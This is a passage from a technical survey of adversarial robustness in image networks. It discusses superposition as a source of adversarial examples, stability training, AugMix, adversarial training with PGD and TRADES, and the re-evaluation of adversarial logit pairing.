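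Geuchen and colleagues summarise another result, that a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has an extremely large number of parameters. A network that large avoids this one obstacle but, as they point out, isn't necessarily robust. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, gradient descent still ends at a fragile solution.

### More features than dimensions

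A network may need to represent more features than its embedding has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied networks that solve this problem by giving features overlapping directions, which they call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the embedding is the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. With directions of length 1, reading out feature j gives

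aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is interference. On ordinary images it stays small, because most features are absent. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their contributions to feature j add up.

This helps the attacker more when the embedding has more features per dimension. If M feature directions are spread as evenly as possible over d dimensions, a change of length s in the feature strengths can move one readout by up to s√(M/d). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 2.2 times as far as without superposition. A single layer therefore amplifies the change only modestly unless it has very many features per dimension, but the effect could build up over several layers.

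Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features are rarely present together, interference causes less error, so the network packs in more of them. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features lay in pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced the number of features per dimension.

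The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct because nobody can measure their superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than on ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. However, a robust network's activations might also be easier to rebuild because it discards fine detail. In another test, projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, increased the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128.

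*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. The input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. With one hidden dimension per class, a linear network could compute every total exactly, so no perturbation could change its answer without also changing the correct label. With fewer dimensions, the classes interfere, and some perturbations change the network's answer while the correct label stays the same.

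For two linear layers, Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for changing class j into class k:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the matrix of the first layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the second layer uses to score the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD follows in any linear network. It is more telling that the perturbations also changed the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with the attacked ones. Attacks also transferred more often between networks with similar arrangements of features, with success rates rising from 5% to 98% as the arrangements converged. Stevinson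 and colleagues report the same kind of structure in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. Compression traces are one kind of predictive but fragile feature. Superposition is also consistent with the relabelling experiment, because Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation that works through interference may activate combinations of features that are useful on clean images. The geometric argument rules out robust classifiers for images spread over a whole sphere, so it does not contradict the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, which constructs a robust classifier for a limited number of separate points.

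The experiments conflict only with the claim that a single cause explains all instability. Predictive features can't explain every case, because Vardi and colleagues obtained fragile networks from random labels, which no feature predicts. Superposition isn't necessary either, because the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has no hidden features that could interfere, yet it misclassified almost every perturbed digit.

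High input dimension and gradient descent aren't enough by themselves to produce features that small changes can move. When Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training images but kept the same number of pixels and training method, the resulting network was much more robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks trained on enlarged images were more vulnerable, although enlarging the images added no new patterns. This suggests a cause other than the patterns in the data.

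Embeddings can be fragile even without training, as in the CaffeNet with random weights that Sabour and colleagues attacked. Neither learned shortcuts nor the biases of gradient descent could have contributed there. Those causes may still matter in a trained encoder, but a successful attack on an embedding is not by itself evidence for them.

Only the work on processing traces changed the training data and then measured how ordinary distortions, in this case JPEG compression and resizing, affected the features. The experiments on relabelled images, gradient descent and superposition all used perturbations chosen to mislead the network.

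## Stability training

Stability training adds a loss term that compares a network's output for an image with its output for a slightly altered copy. Zheng and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 to protect embeddings and labels against JPEG compression, resizing and cropping.

### The objective and one training step

For an image x and a perturbed copy x′, the loss is

L = L₀(x) + αD(f(x), f(x′)).

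L₀ is the task loss, such as the triplet loss for image search. The stability loss D is a distance between the two outputs, and α sets its weight. The copy is x′ = x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Zheng and colleagues wanted networks that withstand distortions such as compression and cropping, but trained them with Gaussian noise instead. They argue that there are too many kinds of distortion to train on each one, and that robustness to one kind doesn't carry over to the others. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so adding it to an image samples nearby images evenly.

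Each training step adds new noise to every image in a clean batch, then runs the clean and noisy versions through the network with the same weights. The task loss is computed from the clean outputs alone and the stability loss from both. If the task loss for an image is 0.40, the two embeddings are 0.15 apart and α is 0.1, the total is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.415. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this total, and the optimiser uses it to adjust the weights. Because the distance D depends on both outputs, the adjustment can move either embedding towards the other, or both.

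Processing two versions of every image doubles the computation in the forward pass. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first trained with the task loss alone. They then added the stability loss and fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers. They state that training the whole network with both losses from the start gave the same performance, but they give no figures.

Fine-tuning only the last layers can make them less sensitive to the directions in which noise moves their input, but the earlier layers will still amplify the noise. The reduced sensitivity helps little if those directions also separate one image from another.

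### Keeping the task loss off the noisy copy

Data augmentation applies L₀ to the noisy copies as well. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on their ranking network, its score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 at σ = 0.2. They call this underfitting, meaning the network no longer learns the ranking task properly.

A likely reason is that strong noise hides detail. On a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.2 has an ℓ2 norm of about 78. The correct order of a triplet may depend on a small difference in colour or shape that this noise covers. With augmentation, the network has to learn the order from images that hardly show the difference, whereas in stability training it learns the order from clean images, and α limits how much accuracy it loses for stability.

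Zheng and colleagues don't report augmentation with a smaller share of noisy images or augmentation confined to the last layers, so the comparison isn't quite even and the fall to 5,065 may overstate the problem. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, made a closer comparison. They trained ResNet-18 networks with Gaussian noise of random strength, up to σ = 0.2 for the two CIFAR data sets and 0.6 for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels. One version used the noisy copies in the task loss, and the other used them only in a stability loss. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under non-Gaussian noise, averaged over three training runs.

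| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise in the task loss | Noise in the stability loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.3% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 60.3% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 30.6% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 59.1% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, noisy | 24.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |

The stability loss gave higher accuracy than noise augmentation in all six rows, by 2.0 to 5.0 points on clean images and 1.0 to 2.9 points on noisy ones. Most of the robustness to noise came from training on noisy images, with either loss. The stability loss mainly helped by preserving more clean accuracy, though this was still up to 3.1 points lower than with ordinary training. Part of this benefit may have arisen because the augmented networks trained on hardly any noise-free images. Tsiligkaridis and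 Tsiligkaridis chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on the test images, so the figures are probably a little high.

### Distances for embeddings and for class probabilities

For embeddings, Zheng and colleagues use the Euclidean distance ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂. They make a noisy copy of each of the three images in a training triplet, and the stability loss compares each image with its own copy. The embeddings have 64 entries and unit length.

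A classifier gives probabilities P for the clean image and P′ for the noisy one. Here the stability loss is

−Σⱼ Pⱼ log P′ⱼ.

Zheng and colleagues call this the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but their formula is the cross-entropy. The KL divergence is Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/P′ⱼ), which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of P. For P = (0.7, 0.3) and P′ = (0.5, 0.5), the cross-entropy is 0.693, the entropy of P is 0.611 and the KL divergence is 0.082.

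Minimising the KL divergence and minimising the cross-entropy can train the network differently. If noise has no effect and both outputs are (0.7, 0.3), the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.611. If both outputs are (0.99, 0.01), the cross-entropy is 0.056. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore also pushes the network towards confident predictions, even for images on which it is already stable. If the software treats P as a fixed target when it computes the gradient, the entropy of P is constant and the two losses have the same gradient. Zheng and colleagues don't mention doing this.

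### Why stability needs a second objective

A network that gave every image the same embedding would have a stability loss of zero, and only the task loss prevents this. With a constant embedding, the distances from the query to the similar and the dissimilar image are both zero, so every triplet has a loss equal to the gap g. The network can lower that loss only by placing dissimilar images further from the query than similar ones.

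Shorter distances between near-duplicates are weak evidence of success, because training may have shrunk all distances together. One also has to check that different images remain apart. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, include this check in a test for world models, which are networks that predict how the embedding of a scene will change after a sequence of actions. They measure how far a visual perturbation moves the predicted embeddings and take the 90th percentile of these distances. They then count how often the predictions for two different states are further apart than this value plus a margin. A network that gives every scene the same embedding fails this second part of the test, even though perturbations don't move its predictions.

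### What the loss measures when the noise is weak

Weak Gaussian noise moves an embedding by about σ‖J‖_F, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian at x. For the squared distance, this means

mean of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖_F².

With a squared distance, stability training penalises the embedding's average sensitivity to all pixel values. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, prove that the squared loss divided by the noise variance σ² is an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F², as the noise shrinks to zero.

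Adding noise avoids computing J, which has 9.6 million entries for an embedding of 64 numbers and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, but the estimate from one noisy copy can be far off. If the embedding responds to only one direction in the input, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over a batch of images reduces this error. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes a method that adds ‖J‖_F² directly to the training loss.

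A smaller ‖J‖_F² may not help against an attack, because ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values of J, and an attacker can perturb the input only in the direction corresponding to the largest one. Suppose J has 64 singular values, all equal to 1, and training halves 63 of them but leaves the last unchanged. The sum falls from 64 to 16.75, so random noise moves the embedding only about half as far, but a perturbation in the unchanged direction moves it as far as before.

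Even if training shrinks every singular value, a chosen perturbation of a 224 × 224 image can have up to 388 times the effect of random noise of the same length. A network that tolerates very visible random noise could therefore still be unstable under perturbations too faint for a person to notice.

The formula is only a guide to what Zheng and colleagues did. They used the distance itself rather than its square, and for weak noise this distance averages between 0.8 and 1 times σ‖J‖_F. Their best-documented embedding also used σ = 0.2, which is not weak noise. Zhou and Wang measured DINOv2 and found that the linear approximation was already inaccurate at σ = 0.05.

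The weak-noise formula for classifiers has an additional factor. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis show that the mean KL divergence is about

(σ²/2) Σₖ pₖ‖∇ₓ log pₖ‖²,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, the sum equals p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the difference between the class scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are tied and 0.0099 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The same sensitivity of the scores thus costs 25 times less on a confidently classified image. A classifier trained in this way can have stable labels and still have an embedding that moves a good deal. Anyone who needs the embedding for search would do better to apply the stability loss to the embedding itself.

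Data augmentation has a similar effect to stability training when the noise is weak. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) uses the same kind of weak-noise approximation to analyse how Gaussian input noise affects a training loss. For the squared error (f(x) − y)² of a network with a single output, the mean loss on noisy copies is approximately the clean loss plus σ²‖J‖_F² and a term proportional to f(x) − y. Once the network fits its training examples, the last term is close to zero, and augmentation penalises nearly the same quantity as stability training. The large difference in ranking scores at σ = 0.2 is therefore probably due to the strength of the noise.

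### The experiments of 2016

Zheng and colleagues searched over σ from 0.01 to 0.4 and α from 0.001 to 1. They tested detection on the 650,000 near-duplicate pairs and on 900,000 pairs of dissimilar images, each dissimilar pair taken from the results of one search query. With σ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the share of JPEG pairs at quality 50 whose embeddings were less than 0.1 apart rose from 76% to 86%, which left about 91,000 pairs at least that far apart.

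Near-duplicate detection also improved. At 98% precision, recall for JPEG copies rose by 3.0%, and at 99.5% precision, recall for thumbnails rose by 1.0%. The training therefore did more than shrink all distances by the same proportion, which would have left recall at a fixed precision unchanged. The gains are small partly because the ordinary network was already good at this task.

The next table gives the ranking scores and the accuracy of the Inception classifier on ImageNet.

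| Test | Ordinary training | Stability training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking, original images | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| Ranking, JPEG quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Ranking, thumbnails of 30,000 pixels | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| Ranking, crops 10 pixels smaller | 7,298 | 7,322 |
| ImageNet, original images | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, JPEG quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet, JPEG quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

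The clearest gain was at JPEG quality 10, where the loss of accuracy compared with clean images fell from 16.7 to 10.0 points. At quality 50, a more usual setting, the gain was only 0.6 points. Accuracy on clean images differed by 0.1 points, which is within the statistical error of 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network achieved higher ranking scores on distorted images than the ordinary network did on the originals. This holds for JPEG copies and crops but not for thumbnails, on which the stabilised network scored 7,172, compared with the ordinary network's 7,312 on the originals. Thumbnails lowered the stabilised network's score by 196 points and crops by 46, compared with 152 and 14 for the ordinary network. Only JPEG compression lowered it by less, 8 points compared with 26. Most of the improvement on crops and thumbnails therefore came from better ranking in general.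 All these differences are small for a test of 14,000 triplets. The stabilised network's 56-point gain on the original images could come from 28 triplets that changed from the wrong order to the right one.

Zheng and colleagues tested stability training only on ordinary distortions, not adversarial attacks.

### A wider comparison with data augmentation

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, tested whether the method works with perturbations other than Gaussian noise. They took 200 ImageNet classes at full resolution, with 450 training images each, and trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs without distortions. Starting from this network, they trained others for 10 more epochs, each with either stability training or augmentation. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, they don't mention restricting the training to the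 last layers.

They used six perturbations in two groups. The noise group contained Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing and the fast gradient sign method. The geometric group contained rotation and shifted crops. For each, they chose a "practical" strength, such as σ = 0.05 for Gaussian noise, quality 30 for JPEG and 30 degrees for rotation.

For the stability loss they used the actual KL divergence, and for the geometric group they also tried a symmetric version,

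½[KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)].

The ordinary KL divergence is asymmetric. It is 0.64 from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) and 1.61 in the opposite direction. This suits a clean image and its noisy copy, because the clean image is clearly the reference. A rotated photograph is as valid as an upright one, so neither should be the reference. The symmetric version made networks trained on rotation more accurate at every angle above zero, but some settings made them less accurate on upright images than the starting network.

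The largest difference between stability training and augmentation was that stability training had a much narrower gap between its best and worst settings, even when the networks using augmentation trained for twice as many epochs. Networks trained with Gaussian noise augmentation did well near the noise strength they had trained on, but some settings greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Mixing in clean images with a probability of one half lessened this loss, but also lowered the best accuracy at the practical noise strength.

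Laermann and colleagues conclude that stability training gave the best network at practical strengths whenever they trained and tested with the same distortion. Their result for Gaussian noise contradicts this, because the best augmented network did better at the practical strength. The comparison also slightly favours stability training, because they tried three values of α but only two augmentation probabilities, and picked the best and worst networks by their results on the test images.

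Stability training and augmentation also differed when networks were trained on one distortion and tested on another. After augmentation with thumbnails, even the best network was nearly 10% less accurate on JPEG images than the starting network, while stability training with thumbnails caused no such drop. For every test in the noise group, augmentation worked best with the test distortion itself, but stability training worked best with Gaussian noise, which supports Zheng and colleagues' choice of noise.

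Training on noise didn't noticeably improve accuracy on rotated or shifted images. This fits the 2016 ranking scores, where training on noise reduced the drop caused by JPEG compression but not the drop caused by crops. Among the geometric distortions, training on shifted crops did improve accuracy on rotated images. Networks trained with both Gaussian noise and rotation, using the symmetric loss, had the best accuracy on rotated images in that comparison.

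Laermann and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method to generate the perturbed copies. Stability training improved accuracy at all attack strengths, and even training with Gaussian noise helped somewhat. Adversarial training did better at medium strengths. As Laermann and colleagues acknowledge, these gains are little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. The attack takes a single step, and its "practical" budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest change in pixel value an 8-bit image can record. If a multi-step search chooses the perturbed copy to maximise the stability loss, stability training becomes a form of adversarial training.

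### Consistency losses and AugMix

The stability loss needs no labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images. Other researchers developed this idea as consistency training. The Π-model, which Athiwaratkun and colleagues analyse, trains a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered versions of an image. Mean Teacher compares the network's output with that of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. Consistency training was meant to improve accuracy when few labels are available, and Laermann and colleagues point out that none of this work examined robustness to distortions. Consistency losses were later also used to train classifiers with certified radii.

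Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, brought the loss back to robustness and replaced the noise with more varied changes. They cite Zheng and colleagues as a precedent. Their software makes an altered copy in three stages:

- It sends the image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation, shearing, shifting, or reducing the number of brightness levels.
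- It averages the three resulting images with random weights.
- It blends this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

The blending keeps the copy recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can turn the image into something unlike any photograph.

Each training step uses the original and two such copies, with class probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃. The task loss applies only to the original, as in stability training. The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

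⅓[KL(P₁‖M) + KL(P₂‖M) + KL(P₃‖M)],

where M is the average of the three. For probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), M is (0.6, 0.4) and the divergence is 0.014. It can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1, while the KL divergence between an image and its copy has no upper limit. A single badly distorted copy therefore can't dominate the training step.

AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4% (both measures are relative to AlexNet). Zhang's blur achieved a mean flip rate of 51.2% in the same comparison. AugMix also lowered the error rate on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

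Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations from training that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of brightness and contrast, but kept rotation and shifting, which are both among the ten changes in ImageNet-P. Training on shifts therefore partly explains why the flip rate for shifted images fell from 43% to 25%. The flip rate for snow, which was not used in training, fell from 66% to 38%.

To test how much of this is due to the stability loss, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with and without each component and measured its error rate on corrupted CIFAR images.

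| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and divergence loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed operations | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed operations and divergence loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Mixed operations alone account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10, and the divergence loss accounts for the other 1.9. On CIFAR-100, the loss accounts for 3.9 of the 17.4 points gained. Most of the improvement comes from the variety of the altered images, and the loss helps the network learn more from them.

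Training with Gaussian noise and training with AugMix protect against different kinds of corruption. Using a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis measured 90.0% accuracy under noise for their Gaussian stability loss and 82.4% for AugMix. Averaged over all kinds of corruption, AugMix was more accurate, at 87.9% against 85.1%. Training with both reached 90.9% under noise and 90.0% overall. They suggest that AugMix mainly covers smooth, large-scale changes, while Gaussian noise covers fine ones.

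### Paired clean and degraded images

A more recent variant uses the expected distortions themselves. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) trains a classifier to tell generated images from photographs. Compression easily disturbs such classifiers because they rely partly on faint traces left by the generator. The system adds a small two-layer classifier to a DINOv2 encoder with fixed weights.

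For each training image they make a second version. Half the time it is the same as the first, and otherwise it has been compressed, blurred or reduced in size. The loss is

task loss (clean) + task loss (degraded) + 0.5 × feature loss + 0.1 × prediction loss.

The feature loss is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the clean input and its degraded copy. The prediction loss is a symmetric KL divergence between their class probabilities, with the clean probabilities as a fixed target. The method also applies the task loss to the degraded copy, which Zheng and colleagues do not, so it combines augmentation with stability training.

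On images from nine generators, accuracy without degradation fell from 86.2% to 85.3%. Average accuracy over eight degradations, all of kinds used in training, rose from 64.0% to 73.1%. Degradation therefore reduced accuracy by 12.2 points instead of 22.2. At JPEG quality 30, accuracy rose from 52.3%, close to guessing, to 69.5%.

In Yang and colleagues' ablation, the improvement appears to come from augmentation, although they attribute it to the two consistency losses. The last column shows averages over three JPEG quality settings.

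| Training | Clean | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 86.2% | 54.1% |
| Degraded copies and feature loss | 84.6% | 70.7% |
| Degraded copies and prediction loss | 84.8% | 72.9% |
| Degraded copies and both losses | 85.3% | 71.1% |

With a fixed encoder, the feature loss has no effect, because it depends only on the embeddings, which training can't change. The second row is therefore plain augmentation, which alone accounts for 16.6 points of the gain under JPEG compression. The last two rows likewise describe the same training, so their 1.8-point difference presumably comes from chance or an unreported difference between the runs. The prediction loss seems to add between 0.4 and 2.2 points to augmentation, which is hard to distinguish from a variation of 1.8 points.

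The embeddings in this system are as unstable as before. Only the classifier on top of them has learned to tolerate their movement, so another system that used the same encoder for search or near-duplicate detection would gain nothing. B-Free, an earlier detector that Yang and colleagues include for reference, shows what training the encoder can achieve without a stability loss. Its developers fine-tuned the whole DINOv2 encoder on degraded images with an ordinary task loss, and it averages its predictions over five crops. Its accuracy was 90.1% on clean images and 82.5% on degraded ones, a drop of 7.6 points.

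## Training against worst-case perturbations

Stability training usually draws its perturbations at random, whereas adversarial training searches for worst-case ones. Each training step attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

### Early experiments

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples in the same paper that introduced them. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. Their network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of this size reaches 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout (which switches off random units during training).

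The error fell only when training used perturbed hidden-layer outputs as well as perturbed pixels. Each layer had a separate pool of altered outputs, which were used to train all the layers above. In initial observations, examples made for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those made for the input or the lower layers. The error rates are for clean digits, so they don't show whether the network became harder to attack. Some hidden-layer perturbations may also be impossible to produce by changing pixels.

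Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs each image in a single gradient step. They trained on clean images and perturbed copies with equal weight. Mądry and colleagues later found that training with this method fails when the allowed perturbation is large. The single step produces a narrow set of perturbations, and the network learns to recognise those. It then does poorly on clean images and has no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD).

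### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues therefore train against PGD. They state the goal as

minimise over θ the mean of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the task loss, and the mean runs over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

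1. It moves each image to a random point within the budget.
2. It runs PGD from there with the weights fixed, for 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.
3. It computes the task loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
4. It updates the weights and moves on to the next batch.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds, because rectified units and max-pooling are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

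If the inner maximum of the loss is close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget can change the image's predicted label. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a small training loss does not guarantee that the prediction is stable.

Robust classification also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the digits from clean images. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times as wide as the standard one classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

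The attack accounts for most of the compute used in training. With 7 PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one. The attack steps take somewhat less compute than the update because they need no gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute as one without it.

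### Paired losses with a searched copy

The min-max objective trains the network to label the perturbed image correctly. Its loss does not include the clean image, so it does not compare the outputs for the two images. Virtual adversarial training (Takeru Miyato and colleagues, 2015) and TRADES (Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keep the paired loss of stability training but search for the perturbed copy.

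| Method | Loss | Perturbation δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability training | L₀(x) + α D(f(x), f(x + δ)) | Gaussian noise |
| Virtual adversarial training | L₀(x) + α KL(P(x)‖P(x + δ)) | Maximises the KL term within ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε |
| TRADES | L₀(x) + β KL(P(x)‖P(x + δ)) | Maximises the KL term within a budget, usually ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |

Here P(x) stands for the network's class probabilities and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both searches use the network's own prediction for the clean image in place of the correct label. Virtual adversarial training can therefore also use unlabelled images, and Laermann and colleagues class it as a consistency method.

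Virtual adversarial training and TRADES must both start their searches from a small random perturbation, as the label-free attack on embeddings does. Virtual adversarial training usually computes one gradient there and takes a single step of length ε in the gradient's direction. TRADES runs PGD on the divergence.

The two terms of the TRADES loss address the two ways a network can fail under attack. The task loss addresses clean images that the network already misclassifies. The KL term addresses images that the network classifies correctly but that have a decision boundary within the perturbation budget. The coefficient β sets the balance between the two terms, and Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

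### One training step on a linear model

A small example shows how the search changes what a network learns. A two-class model computes a score w·x from 101 input values and gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Its weight is 1 for the first value and 0.2 for each of the others. In an image of class A, the first value is 1 and the other hundred are 0.05 each. The score is 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 88%.

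With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers every value by 0.1, because all the weights are positive. The first value becomes 0.9 and the others become −0.05. The score falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the label changes. The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is 0.37. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically shifts the score by only 0.22, and the divergence averages about 0.003.

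The next table shows the model after one gradient step with the learning rate, α and β all set to 1. The last column gives the score under a new attack on the updated model.

| Training step | First weight | Each other weight | Clean score | Score under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.200 | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary training | 1.12 | 0.206 | 2.15 | −0.02 |
| Stability training, σ = 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.206 | 2.15 | −0.02 |
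| Adversarial training | 1.47 | 0.174 | 2.34 | 0.46 |
| TRADES | 1.26 | 0.175 | 2.14 | 0.26 |

A step on the task loss increases each weight by its input value times one minus the probability of the correct class. Ordinary training adds 0.12 × 1 to the first weight and 0.12 × 0.05 to each of the others, so the model relies slightly more on all its inputs. In adversarial training, the probability for the perturbed image is 0.475. The first weight grows by 0.525 × 0.9, or 0.47, but the attack has reversed the sign of the small values, so each of their weights shrinks by 0.525 × 0.05, or 0.026. The model shifts its reliance from a hundred weak signals to one strong signal that the attack can't reverse within its budget. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the weak signals are fragile features and the strong one is robust.

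Stability training gives the same result as ordinary training to the precision shown, because the penalty on the noisy copy is small. It would need a much larger α to have a comparable effect.

The search without labels can stop at a smaller, local maximum of the divergence, where every value rises by 0.1, the score rises to 4.1 and the divergence is 0.14. A gradient search that starts on that side will end there and miss the perturbation that changes the label. The TRADES row gives the result when the search finds the larger maximum. The same two directions exist in virtual adversarial training, but under its ℓ2 budget each value changes in proportion to its weight, so the first value moves five times as far as each of the others.

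### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, a paired loss seemed to have brought robustness to ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wrote that all earlier attempts there had error rates of 99% under strong multi-step attacks. They first trained an Inception network on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples, which took about six days with 50 graphics processors computing gradients. Then they added a penalty

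λ · distance(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) are the logits, the class scores before the softmax, and x′ is the adversarial copy of x. They argued that adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label but doesn't tell the network that x′ resembles x more than it resembles other images of the class. The penalty was meant to give the two versions similar embeddings and so to improve the network's internal representations.

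With a budget of 16/255, reported accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% with the mixture alone to 27.9% with the penalty added. An ordinary network scored 0.7%. Gains on smaller images were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

The attacks on ImageNet took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, for a total of at most 20/255. This is barely more than the perturbation budget, so the attacks had little room to correct earlier steps.

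Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps with the same budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attack's target label in 98.6% of cases. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinary network did about as badly at this budget.

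The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said their published figures came from models they hadn't released. The released network was a residual network, while the paper describes an Inception network. Nobody has therefore shown that the original 27.9% would fall to 0.6%, but a 10-step attack is too weak to support the original figure.

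Engstrom and colleagues point to two differences between Kannan and colleagues' method and the min-max objective. Kannan and colleagues trained against attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, whereas the min-max objective allows any wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues' version of the formula also applies the task loss only to clean images, although Kannan and colleagues describe a mixture of clean and perturbed images. The second difference can't be a sufficient explanation, because TRADES shares it and has kept most of its robustness under stronger attacks.

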